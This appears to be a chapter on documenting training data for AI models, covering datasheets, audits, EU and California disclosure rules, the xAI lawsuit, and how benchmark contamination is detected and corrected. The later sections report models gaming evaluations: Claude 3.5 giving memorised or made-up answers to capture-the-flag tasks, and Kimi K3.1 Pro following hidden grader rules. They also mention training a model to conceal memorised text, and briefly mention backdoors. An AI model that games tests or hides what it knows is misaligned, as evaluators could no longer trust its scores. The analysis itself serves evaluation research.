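Outsiders can learn what a developer included in a corpus, or filtered out of it, by examining the data or reading the developer's description. In 2018 two groups of researchers proposed standard forms for such descriptions. The forms suited datasets whose makers knew what was in them, but they suit web corpora much less well. Efforts to document web corpora have relied first on volunteers who inspect public data and more recently on disclosure laws.

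### Datasheets and data statements

Electronic components come with a datasheet that lists their operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed the same for datasets. Their form has over fifty questions in seven groups, which run from the reasons for creating the dataset to its maintenance. Shortened, some of them are:

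- Who created the dataset, for what purpose, and who paid for it?
- If it is a sample, what is the larger set, and how did the makers check that the sample represents it?
- Who collected the data, and how much did they earn?
- Did the people in the data know about the collection, did they consent, and can they withdraw their consent?
- Did the makers keep the raw data?

Gebru and colleagues worded the datasheet questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They wanted dataset makers to read all of them before collecting anything, since someone who has to describe how they will ask for consent may change the plan. For the same reason, they did not want software to fill in the answers. They also warned that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains, so readers must either trust the makers or check for themselves.

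In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender and Friedman (2018) designed a form for documenting collections of speech and text. It begins with the curation rationale, an explanation of which texts the makers chose and why. It then covers the variety of language (English as spoken in Palo Alto, for example), the age, gender, ethnicity and native language of the speakers, and the same details for the annotators. These details matter because language software tends to work better for people who resemble those in its training data. Many papers at the time did not even name the language they studied. Surveys of two conferences found that between 33% and 81% of papers left it out, and in those papers it always appeared to be English.

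One of their worked examples describes about 19,000 tweets that other researchers had labelled for hate speech. Those researchers found the tweets using search terms, and collected the first terms from feminist groups on Facebook. A reader who knows this can guess that the collection has plenty of abuse aimed at women and may lack other kinds.

Poor documentation can mislead people even when a dataset is small. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes the German Credit dataset, a sample of bank customers that researchers have used since 1994 to predict who is a bad credit risk. Its documentation mixed up the codes for eight variables. Customers listed as living rent-free owned their homes, and those listed as owners were tenants, so anyone who used the data to study how lenders treat tenants was studying the wrong customers. The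 statistician Groemping worked out the right codes from old papers about the data and published a corrected version in 2019.

Full datasheets take a lot of work. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) has them for only three popular datasets, including German Credit, and uses a much shorter format for the rest.

### Questions that nobody can answer for a crawl

The makers of TIMIT, the 1988 speech collection, could report how many people had spoken and what share were men, but nobody knows how many people wrote the pages in a web crawl or how old they were. Bender and Friedman expected this problem with web text and still thought it useful to state that the information was missing.

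Surveys of a website's users can supply some of the missing information. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 survey in which 67% of Reddit's users in the United States were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. This is some evidence about whose votes selected the web pages GPT-2 was trained on, but not about who wrote those pages.

For a web crawl, the answer to the questions about notice and consent is that nobody notified the people who wrote the pages or asked for their consent. It is impractical to contact the writers of billions of pages, many of them anonymous, and a writer who objects later has no simple way to remove a page's influence from a model already trained on it. The makers of a crawl can still answer questions about their own actions, such as which crawls they used, which filters they ran and whether they kept the raw pages.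 Hugging Face answered many of these questions for FineWeb. Makers can therefore document thoroughly how they built a web corpus while recording almost nothing about who and what is in it.

Bender and colleagues use the term documentation debt for the result, when datasets are "both undocumented and too large to document post hoc". They recommend budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much data as can be documented within that budget.

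Taken literally, this is a very strict limit. A hundred people reading 250 words a minute as a full-time job could finish GPT-2's training text in under three years, but would need about 80 years for GPT-3's and 2,500 years for Dolma 3. A developer who followed the rule literally would have had to stop at about the scale of GPT-2. Bender and colleagues might have accepted that, since they doubted that ever larger models were worth building. Under a looser reading, developers could describe each source and check samples from it. This would allow much larger corpora, but the samples would miss anything rare.

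### Auditing after the fact

Auditors look for problems in finished datasets. In *Large Datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) audited ImageNet and other image collections that took their categories from WordNet. They used software to estimate, among other things, the age and gender of the people in ImageNet's pictures and how likely each picture was to be pornographic. According to Paullada and colleagues, the audited collections contained pornographic pictures of women and pictures taken or used without consent.

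The makers of 80 Million Tiny Images gathered thumbnail pictures by searching the web for WordNet's words. After an audit, they withdrew the whole dataset and asked people to stop using it. Withdrawal does not delete the copies that others have downloaded, or datasets made from them. CIFAR-10, a labelled selection from Tiny Images that researchers used to develop many architectures, is still in use. Longjohn and colleagues note that there is no standard procedure for withdrawing a dataset and that makers often do so without giving a reason.

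Software can help researchers decide where to look, but Paullada and colleagues credit patient manual work with the most disturbing discoveries in datasets. They mention Pipkin, who spent hundreds of hours watching every clip in an MIT video dataset and suggested that the people who make such datasets may know them less well than the workers paid to label them.

Text in less common languages had more basic problems. In *Quality at a Glance* (2022), Kreutzer and colleagues checked samples from 205 single-language collections in large public web corpora. At least 15 contained no usable text, and many others had the wrong language label. A developer could have trained on one of these collections and reported that the model covered the language on the label.

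Small samples are enough to find faults that affect half of a collection, but not rare ones. If a share q of the items is harmful, the chance that a random sample of n items includes at least one of them is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If one image in a million is illegal, a sample of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of including one, and an auditor would need to sample about three million images to have a 95% chance of finding one. Removing all the illegal images requires searching the entire collection.

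This matters because some rare material is extremely harmful. In 2023 researchers at Stanford found child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, the collection that supplied ImageNot's pictures. Its makers took it offline and later released a cleaned version. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) points out that the public knows about such material only because outsiders could examine the dataset. A company's private image collection may have the same problem without anyone outside the company knowing.

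The Data Provenance Initiative, a group that traces where datasets come from, audited the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets. Longjohn and colleagues report that 69% of these datasets had an "unspecified" licence on Hugging Face, the site where many developers get their data. The original maker may have set conditions that were left out when somebody uploaded a copy. Developers often cannot tell from the listing whether they are permitted to use the data.

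### Less disclosure from the leading companies

All of these audits depended on access to the data, or at least to a list of links, and leading developers now rarely provide either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, 20 of which concern training data. These include whether a company names its five largest sources of licensed data and whether any third party has direct access to the training set.

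The average score was 40.7, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies were especially secretive about their training data, their computation, and how people use their models. None adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

The earlier score of 58 is not directly comparable with the new one, because the team replaced many indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The new companies cannot account for the whole fall, since companies in both editions also lost points. Mistral lost 37, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Harder questions could explain some of these losses, but Wan and colleagues also found cases in which a company had stopped disclosing something it used to publish. Effort also affected the scores, as companies that wrote their own reports for the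 index did considerably better than those for which the team had to search public sources.

A developer that publishes a model's parameters may still disclose little about its data. IBM and AI21 Labs, which release open-weight models, scored 81 on average, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open-weight models are far more influential, averaged 30.

### What the European Union requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, using a template from the European Commission. The template covers public datasets, crawled websites, licensed material, user data and synthetic data. For crawled text, developers must name the largest sites, generally the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. A newspaper could probably find itself on such a list, but the owner of a small site probably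 could not.

The duty to publish a training data summary began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until August 2026. Compliance was poor in the meantime. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found only five summaries to grade in March 2026, most of them from developers of open models. Apertus, from the Swiss AI initiative, got the top grade throughout. Hugging Face's summary for SmolLM also passed, and only Microsoft's summary for Phi failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summary that followed the template.

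Five summaries are too few to show how well the template works, and developers who publish early are likely to be the most willing. The summaries do show that a small team can write an adequate one, which makes it hard for a large company to argue that the work is too burdensome. But open developers have less to lose from disclosure, since they have often published the details already.

European privacy law also applies. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* for public consultation. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that scrapes personal data must normally inform the people concerned. Under the draft, the company may not have to contact each person if doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort.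 This exception would cover many web crawls, though the company must still meet the law's other conditions.

Companies usually rely on a legal basis called legitimate interest. They must show that they have such an interest, that they need the personal data to pursue it, and that the rights of the people in the data do not outweigh it. The Board suggests excluding sites whose owners clearly object to scraping and sites that by their nature contain certain kinds of personal data. It also suggests making an inventory of the data before collection, which is close to what Gebru and colleagues wanted from a datasheet. Health records, political opinions and other sensitive data have stricter protection, and a company whose crawler collects them by accident may still break the law if it has done nothing to prevent this.

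### California's twelve categories

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to generative AI systems that developers have offered to the public since January 2022. It has no minimum company size. A developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training datasets that covers twelve topics, which a legal analysis on Mondaq lists:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose
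3. the number of data points, which may be a range or an estimate
4. the types of data points
5. whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent, or is entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why
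10. when the collection took place, and whether it continues
11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether development involved synthetic data

Half of the items on the list begin with "whether", the kind of yes-or-no question that Gebru and colleagues had tried to avoid. Almost any large web corpus contains copyrighted pages and personal information, so a developer who confirms this tells the public very little. The list also leaves out notice and consent.

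The first summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic touch on every topic but name no datasets. Both describe broad groups of data, such as public web content, material from partners, user data and synthetic text. OpenAI acknowledges "data that may be protected by copyright". Anthropic says that it runs a general-purpose crawler and that personal information is "incidentally" present. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's summary describes the data for its systems collectively, so readers cannot use it to compare its models.

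AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. The state would probably have to enforce it through California's general law against unfair competition. It is unclear how much detail a court would require developers to disclose.

### Trade secrets, compelled speech and lawsuits

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025 to block AB 2013, the state's training data disclosure law. xAI argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak and the Fifth by taking its trade secrets without compensation, and that the law is too vague to follow. In a court filing quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, xAI called AB 2013 a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime". It says that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect.

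On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. His ruling depended largely on what kind of speech the law compels. xAI wanted him to apply strict scrutiny, which would require California to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, for which the state faces an easier test. In the passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, the court reasoned that the disclosures help people decide whether to use xAI's model or a competitor's.

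xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. The judges seemed sceptical of the company's position, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported, and mentioned recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. But one of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, so the law remained in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend AB 2013 for now. A broad ruling for xAI could still help companies challenge other state laws on AI transparency.

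The trade secret claim has some merit. The DataComp-LM contest showed that choosing better web pages can substitute for a lot of computation, so a detailed recipe for a corpus is worth money. But California says that it wants only general descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. The summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic support the state, since neither contains anything a competitor could copy. But they also weaken its argument that the law helps people compare products, because a summary vague enough to protect every secret is unlikely to show a customer how two models differ.

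Developers also withhold details of their training data because disclosure can help the people suing them. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors. Anyone could find the pirated books in a public corpus such as the Pile, but it is much harder to show that a company used pirated books if it keeps its corpus private. Under a voluntary system, the developers who take part are therefore the most exposed to lawsuits. Mandatory disclosure would remove that disadvantage only if it required enough detail to reveal a problem.

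AI researchers who support AB 2013 filed a brief in the appeal. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), they argue that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its training data, because secrecy can hide illegal material and test questions in the data.

### Contents without reasons

Orr doubts that longer lists of what a dataset contains would make developers much more accountable. People who want to challenge a decision need to know why a developer made it and what the alternatives were. He argues that developers build datasets through improvisation and many small choices, then describe the process as if it had followed a neat plan. Readers of such a description cannot tell which choices were open to dispute.

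Researchers could measure which groups' pages C4's blocklist removed most often because Google had described the filtering rule and they could apply it to the same public crawl. Even an accurate list of the corpus's contents would not have revealed the filter or those removals.

The older forms did cover reasons, since data statements open with the curation rationale and datasheets open with the dataset's purpose. California's AB 2013 also requires developers to explain why they processed their data and how it serves the system, so the law's topics are less of an obstacle than Orr suggests. The larger obstacle is that a developer can meet a "high-level" requirement with a sentence such as "we filter the data to improve quality", which is true of almost every corpus. Even a fuller explanation would be the developer's own account, and checking it would require access to the data.

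## Test questions in the training data

Readers can seldom tell from a general description of a corpus whether it contains questions later used to test the model. The presence of test questions in training data is called contamination. A contaminated test is no longer independent of the model, which may answer a leaked question from memory. Large web corpora almost always contain some test questions, but finding out how much they have raised a particular score is much harder.

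### How the questions get in

Zhang and colleagues describe three ways test questions get into training data. Benchmark designers usually publish their questions on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where crawlers find them. Many designers also build questions from text that is already on the web, as the designers of SQuAD did with Wikipedia, so a model may have read the passages but not the questions. Evaluators who test a company's model over the internet have to send it every question, which the company can store and use to train a later model. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) also list as sources blog posts, teaching materials, written-up solutions, and post-training collections that include benchmark questions.

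Dodge and colleagues, who studied C4's blocklist, also found that C4 contained up to 14.4% of the test examples from some standard benchmarks. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) collects 317 reports of test sets turning up in training corpora or models. For instance, the Pile contained parts of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. A report counts as contamination even if only a tiny share of a test has leaked, so the number of reports shows how common leaks are but little about their size.

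### Searching for matching words

Developers usually look for leaks by searching the training data for n-grams, sequences of n consecutive words, that also occur in a test. For GPT-3, OpenAI used sequences of 13 words and ignored capitals and punctuation. When a sequence matched, the program cut it out of the training document along with a 200-character window around it. It then discarded any remaining piece shorter than 200 characters, and removed the whole document if the cuts had split it into more than ten pieces. The team had first removed every document with at least one match, but this threw out entire books because a Wikipedia article in some test had quoted one line from them.

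The sequence length is a compromise. Short sequences match stock phrases, and even long ones can. Zhang and colleagues found that the Pile shares the words "Which one of the following could be a complete and accurate list of the" with questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Long sequences miss slightly edited questions. A 25-word question contains 13 sequences of 13 words, all of which include its middle word, so changing that word prevents any match. OpenAI also ignored any sequence that occurred in more than ten training documents, since most of these were common sayings or legal boilerplate, but this rule would also miss a test question that had been copied onto more than ten web pages.

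A bug then made the filter fail on long documents such as books. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, retraining GPT-3 would have cost too much, so OpenAI kept the model and tried to estimate the effect on its test results. It withheld GPT-3's results on several text-prediction tests because the training data contained nearly all their material.

Even a filter without bugs can only remove tests that already exist. DeepMind filtered Gopher's training data to remove documents that overlapped heavily with some test sets, but *Scaling Language Models* (2021) points out that new benchmarks keep appearing and that retraining a model for each one is expensive. PIQA, a test of practical common sense, came out after OpenAI had assembled GPT-3's training data, but that data still included some of the web pages that PIQA's writers had used.

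Benchmark designers can make filtering easier by adding canary strings, unique pieces of text that filters can look for, to their files. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, introduced the idea, but parts of BIG-bench still ended up in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI stopped using it to evaluate that model. People often copy questions to other pages without the string, and these filters miss those copies.

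### What a leak does to a score

Suppose that a model can solve a share a of a test's questions by itself, that a share c of the questions has leaked, and that the model recalls the answer to a leaked question with probability m. When it recalls nothing, it does as well as usual. Its expected score is then

S = a + cm(1 − a)

A model with a true accuracy of 60% scores 68% if 20% of the test questions have leaked into its training data and it recalls all of their answers. The leak adds 8 points instead of 20 because the model would have solved most of the leaked questions anyway. A weaker model with a true accuracy of 30% would gain 14 points from the same leak, and a stronger one with 90% would gain only 2. If every model has seen and recalls the same leaked questions, contamination therefore narrows the gap in scores between weak and strong models.

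An evaluator who knows which questions leaked could mark them all wrong. The model would then score 0.8 × 60% = 48%, which understates its ability by 12 points, because it gets no credit for leaked questions it could have solved without the leak. Leaving those questions out of the total gives 48/80, or 60%, which is the correct score. But this works only if the evaluator has found every leak and the leaked questions are as hard as the others.

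OpenAI flagged every question that shared a sequence of 8 to 13 words with the training data (2 words for its word puzzles), then compared GPT-3's score on all the questions with its score on the unflagged ones. Three of the more affected tests show what can go wrong with this comparison.

| Test | Questions flagged | Score on all questions | Score on unflagged questions | What OpenAI found in the training data |
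|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 93% | 36.5 | 29.5 | the passages, without questions or answers |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 43% | 86.4 | 86.0 | substantial genuine overlap |
| PIQA | 29% | 82.3 | 79.3 | some of the writers' source pages |

The training data contained none of the answers to DROP, so memorisation is an unlikely cause of the lower score on its unflagged questions. It is more likely that those few questions differ from the rest. On PIQA, a model 25 times smaller lost a similar amount on the unflagged questions, although it had much less capacity to memorise. OpenAI therefore suspected that those questions were harder, but could not prove it, and marked the PIQA result with an asterisk.

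On most tests the two scores were nearly the same. OpenAI concluded that either its search had flagged too much or contamination had little effect on GPT-3. The second explanation is plausible, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 on each crawled page at most once, and models rarely memorise text that appears so few times in training.

### How many copies it takes

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, controlled how many copies of a test set appeared in the training data. They used MATH, a benchmark whose test set contains 5,000 problems from mathematics competitions with worked solutions, about 1.4 million tokens in total. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch on filtered web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the whole test set. The models had to write out a solution rather than choose from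 listed answers.

Up to 10 copies made almost no difference to the scores. At around 100 copies, the scores jumped to their highest level, and larger models gained more than smaller ones. When the team reworded the problems but kept the numbers, or changed only the numbers, the scores fell back to the near-zero level of uncontaminated models. The models had memorized the solutions without learning any mathematics they could use on other problems.

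These models were far too small to solve competition problems by reasoning, so the experiment cannot show how a leak affects a model that already solves half of them. The leaked share of the training data was also very large. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training tokens, but they would make up about 0.002% of a 6-trillion-token mixture like Olmo 3's.

It therefore matters whether the effect of contamination depends more on the number of copies or on their share of the training data. The evidence suggests that diluting the copies with fresh text weakens the effect. Schaeffer and colleagues cite work by Bordt and colleagues (2025), who contaminated models of up to 1.6 billion parameters with multiple-choice questions and found that the effect faded as training continued on fresh text. Schaeffer's team saw the same with MATH when they trained models for up to 16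 times longer. More fresh text lowered the loss on the test solutions for uncontaminated models but raised it for heavily contaminated ones, which were presumably forgetting what they had memorised. This reversal began at 32 copies for the 34-million-parameter model and at a single copy for a model with 93 million parameters.

Many current models train on so much text that a few stray copies of a test early in pretraining may have little effect. Test questions that appear near the end of training, or in post-training, are diluted less because less new text follows them. Souly and colleagues' backdoors did not weaken with dilution, perhaps because plenty of ordinary text resembles a mathematics problem but almost none contains a backdoor's trigger.

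A leak shows up in the loss much sooner than in the score. With a single copy of the test set in the training data, most of the models reached a lower loss on the solutions than the irreducible error the team estimated for clean data. If that estimate were right, no amount of computation spent on clean text could bring the loss that low. But the estimate extrapolates from very small models, and a much larger model trained on clean text could well do better than it predicts.

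Recited solutions are also fragile. At a temperature of 0, a program always takes the model's most likely next token, and at higher temperatures it more often takes a less likely one. One wrong token can throw the model off a memorised solution. If it stays on track with probability p at each token, the chance of completing a solution of n tokens is

P = p^n

A model that gets each token of a solution right with probability 0.994 completes 55% of 100-token solutions but only 9% of 400-token ones. Schaeffer and colleagues found a pattern of this kind. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. An evaluator could treat such a large drop as a warning sign of contamination, though this check would miss contamination in tests with short answers, such as a single letter.

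### Leaked facts and practice at the task

A model that has learned a fact, rather than the text of a solution, can still use that fact to answer a reworded question. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) built 2,048 database and programming tasks, each with four possible answers. The right answer depended on an arbitrary private fact, so a model without that fact could only guess and would be right 25% of the time. Singh taught two versions of each model the facts for different halves of the tasks. For every task, one version was taught the fact and the other was not, so differences in difficulty between tasks could not explain the results.

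Exposure to the facts raised accuracy by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task. The gains were almost the same after paraphrasing, at 3.21 to 10.31 points, and were 2.80 to 5.60 points after Singh renamed the database tables or data fields that the tasks used. Rewording a benchmark therefore does not reliably cancel the effect of a leak. Singh taught the facts in post-training, repeated each training record 32 times, and applied the added training at reduced strength during the test, so these gains are not an estimate of the effect of web contamination.

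A fair comparison also has to account for what a model gains from practising the task. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, gave one copy of GPT-2 extra pretraining on test questions from several benchmarks, and another copy the same amount of similar material that was not in the tests. In many cases the similar material helped about as much. If they had compared the contaminated model only with the original, they would have wrongly attributed gains from practice to the leak.

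### Fresh copies and an abandoned benchmark

Evaluators who cannot see the training data can write new questions that no model has seen. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Hugh Zhang, Jeff Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a new set of problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular benchmark of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. Several families of models did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while many of the leading models did about equally well on both.

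The difference between models makes this good evidence of overfitting. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's test set, every model lost accuracy, so the new pictures were probably harder. If GSM1k were merely harder than GSM8K, the leading models would probably lose accuracy too, although a very capable model might lose too little to notice.

Dates can also help detect contamination. OpenAI reported strong results for GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and said there was no contamination. Zhang and colleagues describe a later check in which GPT-4 solved all ten of the pre-2021 problems tested and none of the more recent ones. The sample is small, but differences in difficulty would have to be extreme to produce such a result.

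Leaks can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Developers test hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. According to Zhang and colleagues, the research group Transluce found that Claude 3.5 "solved" some broken exercises by producing answers it had memorised or made up. An evaluator who saw only the score would have counted these as successful attacks.

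SWE-bench Verified became one of the main tests of coding ability. It has 500 tasks based on real problems in open-source software, and the original fixes are public. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI found that some of the problems had been in leading models' training data. It also examined 138 tasks that models often failed, and at least 59.4% had checks that rejected correct solutions.

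That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The two faults make each other worse, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass a faulty check that may reject a good programmer's solution. Near the top of the ranking, a higher score could therefore reflect better memory instead of better programming.

### Reciting the test

The most direct evidence of contamination is a model that writes out test questions that are not in its prompt. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested four base models from Chinese companies for this in November 2026. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it continue writing after its answer. A program checked the continuation for other questions from the same test. It counted a question only if the whole question matched, including the correct answer and all the answer options or other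 context.

Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96% of HumanEval, 85% of OpenBookQA (elementary science questions) and 80% of GSM8K. It often wrote the questions in the same order as the published file, and in one programming problem it reproduced the misspelling "examble". The model had therefore almost certainly trained on copies of the test files, although the study does not show whether Baidu included them on purpose.

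The team then marked every recited question wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base fell much less, from 77.95 to 76.48. About a third of that loss came from WinoGrande, a test built from pairs of nearly identical sentences, so a model shown one sentence can easily produce the other. Qin and colleagues do not count those matches as evidence of a leak.

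Marking leaked questions wrong understates ability, as in the example with 60% and 48%, and the effect here is large. The table's last column instead leaves out the recited questions, using the study's published figures.

| Test | Recited by ERNIE | Original score | Recited questions marked wrong | Recited questions left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% (of 6 problems) |
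| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 34.6% | 59.2% | 32.8% | 50% |
| Average of 20 tests | | 85.2% | 68.6% | about 84% |

On GPQA, ERNIE correctly answered 76% of the questions it recited but only 50% of the others. The other three models scored between 48% and 51% on the whole test and recited none of its questions completely, so ERNIE's lead on GPQA probably came from the leak. The gap was much smaller on GSM8K, at 92% for recited questions and 86% for the others.

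ERNIE would still rank first without the recited questions, but the resulting average of 84% is probably too high. ERNIE may have trained on many questions that it did not recite word for word, and only six HumanEval problems remain. The study is strong evidence that ERNIE's training data included the tests and that its original scores are not a fair basis for comparison, but it does not show that contamination added 16.6 points.

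### Hidden rules in agent tests

In Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents, an agent carries out tasks by typing commands, and a program checks the result against rules that the agent may not have seen. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research reported in November 2026 that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from Moonshot AI, described such hidden rules as part of its instructions in 23% of its attempts. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When they edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, Kimi K3.1 Pro still followed the hidden rule.

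Qin and colleagues repeated part of this work with one attempt per task. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, and the older Kimi K3 did so on 1. When the researchers wrote the start of each model's reasoning as a list of its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro added hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks and Kimi K3 on 6.

In one task, the model had to harmonise a tune in the style of a Bach chorale. It listed the exact ranges that the hidden check used for all four voices, although the task gave none. But harmony textbooks give fairly standard ranges for each voice, so the model could have learned them there instead. Another language model judged which statements counted as hidden rules, so some of the 9 and 34 may also be good guesses. Guessing is a less likely explanation for the difference between the two Kimi models and the failure to adapt to edited tasks. Neither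 result shows how the rules got into the training data.

### Why outsiders often can't tell

Outsiders have one advantage when they look for leaked tests, because a published benchmark gives anyone the long, exact prompts that bring out memorised text. Researchers can give the model half of a question and see whether it completes it. They can also check whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the words of a test, or higher probability to the questions in their published order than in other orders.

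The last method has a clear statistical basis. If a model wasn't trained on the file, the published order of the questions is no more likely than a random shuffle to receive the highest probability from the model. The chance that it receives a higher probability than all of 99 random shuffles is then 1 in 100. But the method needs the model's probabilities, which companies may not provide, and it fails if the questions entered the corpus separately or in a different order.

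The other methods can produce both false positives and false negatives. A question may be predictable to a model because it is easy or full of common phrases, even if it was not in the training data. Schaeffer's team could see the effect of a single copy on the loss because they had identical models trained on clean data, which outsiders rarely have. Many methods also detect a test only if it appears several times in the training data. Palavalli and colleagues note that most methods look for complete, unaltered test sets and often miss partial or scattered leaks.

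Outsiders can sometimes prove that test questions leaked into a model's training data, but they can hardly ever rule it out. Qin and colleagues warn that a model may have been trained on the questions even if no one finds it reciting them. Post-training can make memorised text harder to extract, as it did with ChatGPT, and Zhang and colleagues add that a developer could deliberately train a model not to reveal it.

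### What developers disclose

A developer with the training data can check much more directly whether it contains test questions. Zhang and colleagues examined the main models of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024, to see whether readers could judge the overlap between training and test data. Nine developers had disclosed enough for readers to do so. Four of them had released their training data, and five, including OpenAI for GPT-4 and Meta for Llama 3.1, had published an analysis or described how they removed test questions beforehand. Three of the nine disclosed this information after the researchers contacted them.

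The paper's table shows 21 developers that had not disclosed enough, although one sentence in the text gives the number as 23. Google had given too few details about its method for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the table lists no analysis for the other 20, including Anthropic, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI.

The survey gave credit for any meaningful figure with a clear description, even if the method was poor, so the nine include GPT-4 despite the doubts about its Codeforces results. The figures are also hard to compare, because developers choose different sequence lengths and different rules for what counts as a match. For example, OpenAI searched for 13 matching words for GPT-3 but 50 matching characters for GPT-4.

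Zhang and colleagues tried to persuade developers to use the same tests and software. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed some interest, but most developers had little incentive to join, because they could advertise their scores without publishing the overlap, and publishing a high overlap would cast doubt on those scores.

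## Comparing models that prepared differently for the test

Even if developers could find and delete every test question in their training data, their models' scores would still be hard to compare, because one model might have been trained on thousands of similar questions and another on none. ImageNet's rankings were stable partly because entrants usually trained on the same pictures. Developers of language models choose their own training data, and many choose it with the tests in mind.

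### Training on the test task

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) coined the term "training on the test task" for using knowledge of the kind of task tested, though not the test items, to choose training data. Alibaba included instructions and answers in the pretraining data for its Qwen models. Stability AI rewrote some of the data for StableLM 2 to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by comparing their benchmark scores, much as Hugging Face chose FineWeb's filters. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, which ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and keeps only the top 10% of the text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard such practices as acceptable, or at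 least unavoidable.

They measured the effect on 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided the models at November 2023, around the time developers' reports began to mention these practices, and fitted a formula to the scores:

A = α·max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r

A is a model's accuracy, C is its pretraining compute, and r is the score from random guessing. Models only guess until their compute reaches a threshold, whose logarithm is c_e. Above it, accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, at a rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. Suppose accuracy on a test with four options rises by 15 points for every tenfold increase in compute. An older model with 100 times the threshold compute would score 25 + 2 × 15 = 55%, and a newer one would score 55% plus θ.

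The newer models led by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models gained much more, and some rose from chance to well above it. The difference between newer and older models fell to about half a point on each test and was not statistically significant. Models trained with more compute still scored higher, so the fine-tuning had not pushed every model to the same score.

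### Recreating the gap

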